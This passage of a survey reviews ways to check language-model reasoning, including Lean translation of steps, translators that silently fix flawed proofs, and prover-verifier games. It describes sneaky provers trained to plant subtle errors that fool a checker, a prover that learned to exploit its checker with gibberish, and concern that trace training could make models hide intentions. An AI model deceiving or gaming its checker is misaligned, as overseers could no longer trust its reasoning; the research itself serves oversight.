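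Line 4 has a similar problem. If the translator writes only "4 × 6 = 24", Lean accepts it. If the translator writes that 24, 48, 72 and 96 are the only numbers up to 100 divisible by both 4 and 6, Lean can disprove it by testing all hundred numbers.

### Which steps to translate, and when

Many steps, such as plans and reflections, contain nothing to translate, and others involve ideas that are very hard to express formally. A system can try to translate every step or only the ones that matter. Either way, it should report any steps it doesn't translate as unchecked instead of counting them as passed.

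Translating a trace after it is finished lets the solver reason in any format, but the translator may repair errors in the trace, as earlier sections described. Checking steps during the reasoning can catch an error before the solver builds on it, but the solver has to write in a format that a program can read.

Lean can express general rules and has a large library of mathematics, but its proofs are hard to write. A language built for reasoning traces is easier to use and can cover plans or family relationships, but it usually leaves some of the judgments to a model.

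### Single steps in Lean

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate a finished solution into Lean one step at a time. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A model splits the solution into steps without changing the words.
2. GPT-4o decides whether a step needs checking. If it does, GPT-4o writes a Lean statement with the earlier results as premises and the step's result as the conclusion.
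3. Lean checks that the statement is well formed. The translator gets up to three attempts.
4. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one.

Every step is in one of four final states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. The prompt allows GPT-4o to skip simple, intuitive steps, but not numerical operations, and requires a theorem that supports each remaining step. For line 7, the obvious theorem is that the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, which supports the step but omits the rule.

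The system can express more than arithmetic. In one example, it translated the rule that a number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three. So it could also translate the false rule in line 7, if the translator detected that the step relied on a rule.

The premises need checking too. In another example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean statement has the premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, and Lean confirms the $36. If the solver had misread "60% off" as "60% of" and the translator had copied the mistake, the premise would contain 0.6 instead, and Lean would confirm the wrong price of $24.

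In a sample of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (70.6%, although the paper reports 72.2%) became valid Lean statements. The rest either needed no check or couldn't be translated. The prover proved 25,017 of the statements, or 57% of all steps. Only 3% of the statements concerned geometry, which is hard to express in Lean. The prover succeeded on 72% of those, compared with 82% in number theory.

A valid statement may still mistranslate the original step. GPT-4o-mini compared the statements with the original steps and rated 80.9% of the statements a good match and 18.6% a poor one. The published counts imply that between 44% and 57% of all steps had a statement that was both a good match and proved. These ratings are only a rough guide because a small model made them.

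A failed proof is also weak evidence of an error, because the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may not be good enough. Solutions with the right answer supplied 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the steps that the system translated but couldn't prove. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution over a single failed proof. They use a small neural network to convert the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1, which they combine with the score from a process reward model.

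The table shows the accuracy on MATH-500 when the combined score is used to pick the best of five solutions. The "best other pair" is the best combination of a process reward model with a model that scores whole solutions.

| Solver | One attempt | Majority of five | Best process reward model | Best other pair | With Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 50.5% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
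| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 24.8% | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

The Lean checks beat the best other pair by 0.4 to 2.3 points, or 2 to 12 problems out of 500. Most of the improvement over a majority vote comes from the process reward model. For the two Llama models, a second scorer that doesn't use Lean provides more than half of the remaining improvement, but for the other two solvers it adds little or nothing. Lean's main advantage here is that a successful proof is evidence anyone can recheck, unlike a reward model's score.

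Producing this evidence takes many model queries. Each translated step took an average of about 1 translation attempt and 7 proof attempts. At that rate, checking every step of a 97-step trace would take about 775 queries. When limited to 8 attempts per statement, the prover still proved over 80% of the statements, and this limit would reduce the total to about 360 queries. A process reward model needs roughly one query per step. For the weakest solver, it was sometimes better to generate more solutions and use a checker that required less compute.

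None of the four solvers writes long reasoning traces. In a long trace, a smaller share of the steps would contain anything to translate. Proof attempts could be limited to the steps that the answer depends on if those were identified first.

### Bringing out hidden premises

Many arguments outside mathematics apply a general rule to a particular case. These arguments suit first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and their properties that can express "for all" and "there exists". VeriCoT, a system presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, translates each step into first-order logic and identifies the premises the step needs.

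Suppose a trace about a lease contains the step "The tenant gave notice on 3 May, so the lease ends on 3 June." The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the notice period is one month. Once that premise is written out, a reader can check it against the contract. Without it, a solver would find that the conclusion neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, which usually means something is missing.

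The same approach could expose the error in line 7. "Both numbers are even" doesn't imply that the least common multiple is 12, so the translator has to add a premise. If it adds "the least common multiple of two even numbers is half their product", the solver will accept the inference, but the false rule is now explicit, so a reader who knows some arithmetic, or a model looking for counterexamples, can reject it.

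The translator might instead add the true rule, which divides the product by the greatest common divisor. The inference would still pass, and the reader would see nothing wrong. Each premise should carry a label showing whether it comes from the problem, an earlier step or the translator. Premises from the translator need the closest attention, because they may reflect what the argument requires rather than what the solver believed.

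### A language built for reasoning traces

*VeryTrace* has its own language, in which a trace is a series of changes to a set of recorded values. The translation happens in two stages. A model first reads only the problem and lists its facts, background assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace, because a translator that did might leave out a constraint that the trace violates. A second model then receives the problem, this list and the trace, and rewrites the trace using four types of step:

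| Type | What the step does | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculates a value | A program repeats the calculation |
| Assume | Uses something from the list | A program confirms that it is there |
| Deduce | Draws a conclusion from stated premises | A model judges the inference |
| Conclude | Gives the final answer | A program compares it with what the problem asks for, where it can |

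A program also confirms that every premise is available when a step uses it, and that no step breaks a constraint, such as by moving a robot into a forbidden square. A model judges the constraints that are too vague to calculate. Splitting the checks this way lets the system handle problems that would be awkward to express in Lean. The tests covered competition mathematics, robot planning and family relationships. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a model still decides whether many of the inferences are sound.

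Line 7 could be translated as the calculation 4 × 6 / 2 = 12, which the program would accept. It could also be translated as a deduction, which has to cite its premises. The false rule shouldn't be on the list from the problem, because the model that made the list wasn't given the trace, and no earlier step establishes the rule, so the program would report a missing premise. But the language also allows a looser form of deduction for inferences that don't fit its standard patterns. A translator that used this form could leave the rule out and rely on the model to detect the omission.

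When a check fails, the system returns a specific error report to the solver, for example that the calculation in step 12 gives 42 while the recorded value is 35. The solver then revises the faulty part, and the system translates and checks the new version. The paper reports that this loop improves accuracy in all three areas compared with direct prompting.

Part of the gain could come simply from giving the solver another try. One could test this by telling the solver only that its solution may contain an error, without saying where, and comparing the results. False alarms also matter, because a solver that acts on a mistaken report may replace a correct step with a wrong one. The rejected version should be kept, since the final trace doesn't show which errors the solver made earlier.

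### Checking results while the model is still reasoning

The system interwhen (2026) checks a trace while the model is still reasoning. The model writes its partial results in a form that programs can check, which largely removes the need for a translator.

In the small trace, the model might have to list the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 as soon as it found them. A program could test every number from 1 to 100 and report that 12 was missing from the list in line 4. The model could then correct the list before calculating 37. In a real trace, an early correction might save thousands of tokens. The same program would accept the result of line 7, because 12 is the right number and the format doesn't require the model to give reasons for its results.

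This approach works best for types of problems that recur often with the same structure, such as schedules, puzzles or routes. Someone has to decide which partial results to check and write a program that checks them, which is only worthwhile if the program is used often. The program must also allow for unfinished work. A half-filled puzzle grid can be correct even though some cells are empty, and a program that required a complete solution would keep interrupting the model unnecessarily.

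### Correct proofs of badly argued results

A translator can change an argument even when told to write it out as given. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave the model GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof.

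As with the false rule in line 7, the result is true but the reason given for it is bad. The Lean proof confirms the result without revealing that the original argument was wrong. In a second test, the model replaced a correct proof with a different one, so even a sound argument can pass without being checked.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two aims that the word "autoformalization" covers. One is to find any proof that Lean accepts for a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, which shows that the theorem is true. The other is to translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. Only the second can show whether the text is correct, and it is much harder. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder, in general, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop and which no program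 can solve in every case. But this claim is about all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often a translator will fail on an ordinary proof.

Their main example is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It addresses a famous question about whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version, and the two differ. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean statement is weaker because it requires m + 5. In the Lean version, another bound contains an extra quantity and has a substantially different proof.

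The researchers make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the Lean code may prove the theorem while some of the paper's argument remains unchecked. That is a serious gap for a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate estimates.

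Finding such differences may be easier than avoiding them. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to the first estimate and asked it to look for discrepancies, it found the mismatch in under four minutes. They already suspected that part of the proof, so the test doesn't show how well a model would search an entire paper. Still, such a comparison takes little effort compared with the original proof, so running one on every important intermediate result would make sense.

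### Testing whether two statements are equivalent

Another way to check a translation is to compare it with a formal version that an expert has approved. If a prover can derive each statement from the other, the two are logically equivalent. *ProofBridge* (2025), a system that translates theorems together with their proofs into Lean, uses an equivalence test in addition to Lean's own checks.

For line 7, this test could show that a translation had lost part of the line's meaning. The general rule implies that the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, because one can set a = 4 and b = 6. But this single case doesn't imply the general rule, so the test fails in that direction.

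When both statements are true, the test is less reliable. Any two statements that Lean can prove are logically equivalent, so "the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". A strong prover can prove each one separately and report a match. Experimenters therefore have to restrict the prover to rewriting one statement into the other. A restricted prover will fail on some pairs that do match, so a failure doesn't prove that the translation is wrong. A success is also weak evidence of a correct translation unless the restrictions are known.

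The equivalence test also needs an approved version to compare with, which rarely exists for a new trace, so it is more useful for measuring how good a translator is on a fixed set of examples. For new traces, translating back into ordinary language and planting errors are more practical. An equivalence test on a theorem also can't detect a change in its proof. In the polynomial example, the theorem could match even though the translator had replaced the argument.

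### What Lean covers in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without a Lean version may contain errors.

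OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). These seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, because few people could have read them carefully so soon after the release.

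Coverage also varies between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would at least have told readers where to start.

The time and compute needed for formalization may not be the main obstacle. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* gives OpenAI's figures for the Navier–Stokes result as about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check the Lean version. That adds about a fifth to the time, though hours of work by AI agents are a poor measure of compute. Formalization could take much longer in a field whose basic definitions aren't yet in Lean's library, because someone has to write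 and check those definitions first.

When a result has a Lean proof, the reader still has some checking to do, but much less. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, that contained ten results in a 249-page document, all with formal proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages and read the formal statements and the definitions they use. If a definition is wrong, Lean may have verified a different theorem, perhaps a much easier one. Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, the Reservoir page for a shared collection of Lean statements, explicitly encourages contributors to fix incorrect formalizations.

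A formal proof doesn't make a manuscript readable. Infobae reports that one mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to provide formal proofs where possible and to fund work on understanding the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

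The model's reasoning is even harder to inspect than the manuscripts, because OpenAI released abridged summaries of it for only ten of the 372 families. This doesn't matter for deciding whether a theorem is true if the Lean statement is right and the proof is complete.

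## Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A developer can also train the solver to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge, rather than reworking its text afterward as the previous methods do. Rewarding the solver whenever the checker approves is risky because the solver may learn to get wrong answers approved. A prover-verifier game guards against this by training the checker on solutions from a model trained to fool it.

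### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The prover is a powerful model that always argues for "yes", whether or not that is right. The verifier, which is the checker, is a weaker model that tries to give the correct answer and can ignore the prover's message if it likes. The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists use to study how a limited party can get reliable answers from a powerful one it doesn't trust. Such an arrangement should have two properties:

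- Completeness: when the answer is yes, there is a prover that can always convince the checker.
- Soundness: when the answer is no, no prover can convince it.

In the earlier notation, a complete checker raises no false alarms on suitably written solutions (f = 0), and a sound checker catches every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it (r = 1).

At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. Whether the equilibria are complete and sound depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the checker will exploit any pattern in its messages that separates yes from no, so the prover's best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the checker knows the problem before it commits, it can output the answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, they can reach an equilibrium in which the checker ignores the prover's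 messages. Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements and found that only two guarantee complete and sound equilibria. In both, the checker commits first, before it knows the problem.

In one experiment, the checker had to determine whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. If there was no such plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the checker looked there and answered no. The experimenters then froze the checker and kept training the prover to fool it. The checker still rejected nearly all the false claims, whereas a checker trained with a prover that was always honest rejected none.

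### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to mathematics problems, where the prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it. The same model plays a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect ones. In both roles it tries to convince the checker.

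Let v be the checker's score for a solution, between 0 and 1. Completeness now means that the helpful role solves every problem correctly and every one of its solutions scores 1. Soundness means that every wrong solution a prover of the same kind could write scores 0. The theorem states that if the checker commits first and the prover then makes its best response, reaching an equilibrium is equivalent to having both properties. It rests on these assumptions:

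- The checker's loss is lowest when its score matches the correctness of the solution.
- The prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that fit, more for a higher score.
- Every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution.
- A prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem.

In the proof, the loss at an equilibrium must be zero because a checker that scores every solution correctly has no loss. If some wrong solution still had a score above 0, the sneaky role would gain by writing it. If the helpful role got a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution.

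The theorem doesn't show that a weak checker can be sound, because the flawless checker in the proof could simply know every answer. Anil and colleagues are more explicit about relying on a flawless checker, since they assume from the start that the available checkers include a complete and sound one. The result may also not carry over to real language models, because they choose their words partly at random and their training may never reach an equilibrium.

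Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the new definition of completeness because it requires the prover to solve every problem correctly. A model that gets some problems wrong can still write checkable solutions to the others, so Kim and Lee require a score of 1 only for correct solutions. Their definition seems more useful because it separates the solver's accuracy from the checker's false alarms.

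### One round of training

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training the checker and training the prover:

1. Collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. Train a fresh copy of the checker to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. Keep that checker fixed and train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigns it one of the two roles at random.
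4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones, then begin the next round with the new solutions included.

Half the problems train the checker and the other half train the prover. A program decides which solutions are right by comparing the final answer with the answer key. In step 2, if the right solution scores V₁ and the wrong one V₂, the checker's loss is

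−log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The loss is 0.69 when the two solutions' scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 points higher. The sneaky prompt instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to make the flaw too obvious.

### The reward that worked

The most successful reward for the prover starts from V′, which is the checker's score for a solution minus the average score of the model's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, itself included:

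R = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role

R = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

The alternative reward puts correctness first. A solution that fits the role earns the checker's score, and any other solution earns a fixed −2. The table shows both rewards for four invented solutions to the problem about multiples of 4 and 6. The checker's scores for these solutions average zero, so V and V′ are the same.

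| Solution | Score | Helpful, first reward | Sneaky, first reward | Helpful, alternative | Sneaky, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ends in 33 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Plausible, ends in 37 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Muddled, ends in 33 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Careless, ends in 41 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Under the alternative, the sneaky role earns more for the careless wrong answer than for either right answer, so it can improve its reward just by being wrong, even obviously wrong. Under the first reward, the careless answer and the muddled one both earn −1, and the sneaky role gains nothing from a wrong answer unless its solution is more convincing than average.

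With the alternative reward, the sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly while its solutions became convincing only slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so a checker could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by style, without learning any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It did so easily throughout training with the alternative reward, whereas with the first reward it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. Anyone running such a game could use the same test as a warning sign, since it takes little compute. The researchers had not tuned the alternative reward thoroughly, so it might do better with other settings.

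The first reward also has a drawback. In the helpful role, the muddled right answer gets −1 and the plausible wrong one gets −0.5, so training can favour a slightly convincing mistake over a badly written correct solution. This may partly explain why the method lowers accuracy.

A third version dropped the roles and used only the checker's score as the reward. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the checker, and training stopped when its accuracy fell below 20%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a similar failure in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learned to output empty symbols and gibberish that a trained mathematics checker accepted. A checker that is accurate on normal solutions may therefore be useless for providing rewards until it has also been trained on attempts to fool it.

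### How the game could expose the false rule

The small trace ends in 33, so it counts as right, and the false rule in line 7 is not penalized at first. But when the question is about 4 and 8 instead, a model in the sneaky role can use the same rule to write a plausible solution that ends in the wrong answer, 31, as in the earlier example.

If the checker gives this solution a high score, the sneaky role will write more like it, and in the next round the checker will train on those solutions, labeled as wrong. The checker may then lower the score of any solution that uses the rule, including the one that ends in 33. The helpful role would do better with the correct rule.

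Unlike a rewrite, this would change what the solver writes next time. It works only if the training problems include cases where the rule fails and the checker recognises the rule as the fault. If every problem were about 4 and 6, the game would never discourage the rule, because the labels depend only on the answers.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues ran their experiments on grade-school word problems with models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model for correctness alone. As training went on, the model began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer.

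To find out how this affected readers, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model and made 15,983 judgments. They could reliably judge solutions by the starting model, which had been trained on human-written mathematics. After the model was trained for correctness, its solutions took them longer to judge and they made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model itself often got wrong.

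During training with the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful role's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the model had become much better at solving the problems. The model was still less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, a legibility tax of 20 points.

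This is good evidence that training against a small model can help people, which was far from certain beforehand. However, the 45-second limit puts long solutions at a disadvantage regardless of how clear they are. At 240 words a minute, a contractor reads only 180 words in that time and may never reach the error in a long solution. The instructions stated that readers might not finish. The gap could be smaller with ten minutes per solution, though extra time wouldn't help much with unintelligible text.

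Many adults could also solve the problems in their heads, so some contractors may have done that instead of following the argument. The study reports no control in which contractors saw only the problem and the final answer. The results also can't be used directly in the acceptance formula, because the reported accuracy combines the wrong solutions caught with the right ones accepted.

The size of the loss of accuracy is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues compared the game with training for correctness that continued until the model's text had become hard to read. Stopping that training earlier would have given lower accuracy but better legibility, and they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The model in the helpful role also tended to lose accuracy near the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky role. Some of the 20 points may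 therefore come from this particular design.

### The pilot study and the sneaky solutions

The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study "potentially flawed".

In the pilot, people found the sneaky role's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. Fatigue could explain this, but practice can't, since it should have made the later rounds easier. In the same pilot, rewarding only the checker's score didn't significantly help people. Both results need to be tested again with the rounds in random order, as in the main study.

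The solutions give some idea of the change. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and never did the calculation properly. A later one split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet between two people, with each $50 gallon covering 400 square feet. It was clear and orderly, but it gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per person instead of $75. Another solution from the same round made a less subtle error, stating that November has 11 days.

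A sneaky prover could write the errors for a planted-error audit. It is rewarded in training for getting past a checker, so its errors should be harder to find than random changes to numbers. But the audit would still need a separate test with natural mistakes, which may look quite different from the prover's.

### How strong the checker should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the checker's size by the compute used in its original training, relative to the prover's. Checkers with between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar, stable results. When the checker had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The prover solved fewer problems and wrote long stretches of filler, such as repeated promises to introduce "useful notations".

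When the checker was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the checker didn't get harder to fool over the rounds. The human evidence on readability again comes from the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. A strong checker might also solve the problem independently, which would leave the prover little incentive to explain its solution. They can't rule out that the very small and very large checkers would have worked with other training settings.

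Within the range that worked, larger checkers were more robust. To test this, the researchers trained new sneaky provers from scratch against each finished checker, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a checker with one hundredth of the prover's compute. A checker with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

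It makes sense to start with a checker-to-prover ratio of around one to a hundred, and to attack the checker with new provers before relying on it. The right ratio could easily differ for harder problems. The checker also needs to know the relevant facts, which Phi-3-Mini lacked on the science questions.

### Later tests of the legibility tax

Kim and Lee repeated the ordinary game with much smaller models, using Llama-2-7b as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the checker. On grade-school problems, the starting model solved 9.6%, a model trained for correctness alone solved 57.0%, and the game's helpful prover solved 22.3%. The 34.7-point gap between the last two was larger than in the original study. As in that study, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some training.

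This is evidence that a tax exists, but it is little evidence of how large the tax usually is. Kim and Lee changed several details, including the training algorithm and the prompts, and gave the sneaky role the right answer so that it could avoid that answer. Their checker had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, well outside the range that Kirchner and colleagues found to work. Kim and Lee also point out that the prover had to write its checkable solution without any working beforehand, which could account for some of the loss. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to judge.

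Evidence also suggests that models can be trained for a different kind of legibility without losing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. If the two answers agreed, the trace counted as sufficient. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only for correct answers made its traces less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding a reward for sufficiency and for the answer's dependence on the trace improved both measures, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

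Their test is much easier to satisfy than the checker in the game. The small trace still ends with 41 − 8 after the 33 is removed, so a model would get the same answer with or without the question. The false rule makes no difference, and neither would any other clearly written mistake. The result shows that a developer can make traces more explicit without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show that a weak checker can find the errors in them.

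The two studies also found that training for correctness damages text in opposite ways. The word-problem solutions became longer and then unintelligible. On some of the puzzles, such as matrix manipulation, traces shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. On tasks where the traces had become both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so nothing kept the traces informative.

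Whether ordinary training helps or harms the trace seems to depend on the data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on correct answers sometimes made traces more informative about how a model reached its answer, particularly when the training data included varied problems and instruction-following examples. Models that reasoned better didn't necessarily produce more informative traces.

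General-purpose reward models are unlikely to give higher scores to traces that weaker models can follow. Roytburg and colleagues compared the scores of three such reward models with transfer utility, which measures how much a partial trace helps a weaker model, and found almost no relationship on problems that all twelve solvers had answered correctly. Developers who want traces that weaker models can follow will probably have to reward that quality directly.

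### Applying the method to long traces

The game needs a known answer for every training problem, both to train the checker and to reward the prover. That is realistic for school mathematics, but not for research problems like those in OpenAI's manuscripts, where people are still trying to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on others, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test this.

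Length is another difference. At 240 words a minute, reading a trace of DeltaBench's average length would take nearly 15 minutes, about 18 times as long as the contractors had. An error in such a trace can also be far from the step that reveals it, and a small checker may not be able to connect the two, a problem that a longer time limit wouldn't solve.

In these games the checker reads one message and gives a verdict, but a real exchange can continue after the first solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a model, without training it further, before accepting its answer. The checker could then ask why the least common multiple is 12, which a single written solution may not explain. But the paper stresses that people can misjudge even a check they have been told to carry out, and that an honest model may answer a fair question inadequately.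 Guarantees that assume a reliable checker don't cover these cases.

Using one model for both roles also means that the finished solver has practised writing convincing wrong solutions, and only the prompt determines which role it plays. Separate models would avoid this, and perhaps the loss of accuracy late in each round, but they would take more compute and might drift into different styles more easily.

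Finally, Kirchner and colleagues trained their model to write solutions directly, with no separate trace first. Today's reasoning models usually write a long trace and then a solution, so a developer has to decide which of the two to train. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the trace, which the model uses to think, could limit the model's accuracy and make it more likely to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the trace alone and training a second model to turn it into a justification.

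## Making reasoning checkable without losing accuracy

Kim and Lee tested this division of labor. They trained a solver only to get answers right, froze it, and then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker checker. Training the translator can't make the solver less accurate because it doesn't change the solver. Other researchers keep a single model and add a reward for the quality of its reasoning. This avoids the rewriting step but means training the trace itself, which OpenAI advises against.

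### How the decoupled game works

Kim and Lee's decoupled prover-verifier game resembles the original game but replaces the prover with a translator. In its faithful role, the translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and must write a solution that ends in the same answer as the solver's. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. The checker scores the solutions from both roles.

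Their theorem is that, if the checker commits first, an equilibrium is reached if and only if three properties hold. The proof for completeness (right translations score 1) and soundness (wrong solutions score 0) resembles the earlier one. The new property is faithfulness, meaning every translation ends in the solver's answer. If a translation changed that answer, the faithful role would gain by changing it back, because any faithful translation earns a higher reward than any unfaithful one.

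Unlike the original theorem, this one allows the solver to be wrong. If the solver answers 37 to the problem about multiples of 4 and 6, the faithful role has to argue for 37, and both roles are then rewarded for getting the checker to accept a wrong answer. A sound checker gives both a score of 0. Neither theorem shows that a weak checker can become sound.

Kim and Lee's training reward differs from the one in the theorem. They generate four translations of each solution and normalise the checker's scores to a mean of zero. The table applies their formula for the faithful role to four invented translations.

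| Translation | Normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, very convincing | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Same answer, slightly convincing | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Same answer, unconvincing | −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| Different answer | −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

The last column is meant to stop the translator from learning to defend wrong answers, but it also penalises translations that expose them. When the solver is wrong, the most useful translation makes the error easy to see. The checker would give that translation a low score, so its reward would be −2, the same as for a translation that changed the answer. A very convincing defence of the wrong answer is penalised less, because with four translations a normalised score can't exceed about 1.7. It would make more sense to reward low scores whenever the solver is wrong.

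### What the accuracy figures show

On a test set of 1,024 grade-school problems, translation lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The prover from the ordinary game solved 22.3% of the problems correctly.

Keeping the accuracy is easy, since a translator that copied the solver's solution word for word would score 57.0%. The method is useful only if the translations are easier to check, and the evidence for that is weak. Kim and Lee found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured from round to round. The sneaky role also needed more training steps in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the checker had become harder to fool. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and an early trial with a smaller checker improved the text only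 slightly.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator starts from a complete solution and the ordinary prover does not. A fairer test, which Kim and Lee suggest as future work, would let that prover reason in a scratchpad hidden from the checker. If the ordinary game then reached 50%, most of the separate translator's apparent advantage would disappear.

The experiment used the same small, old models as the ordinary game, and the solver could write at most 2,048 tokens, less than half the average length of a DeltaBench trace. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a translator could find the argument in a long trace full of abandoned attempts.

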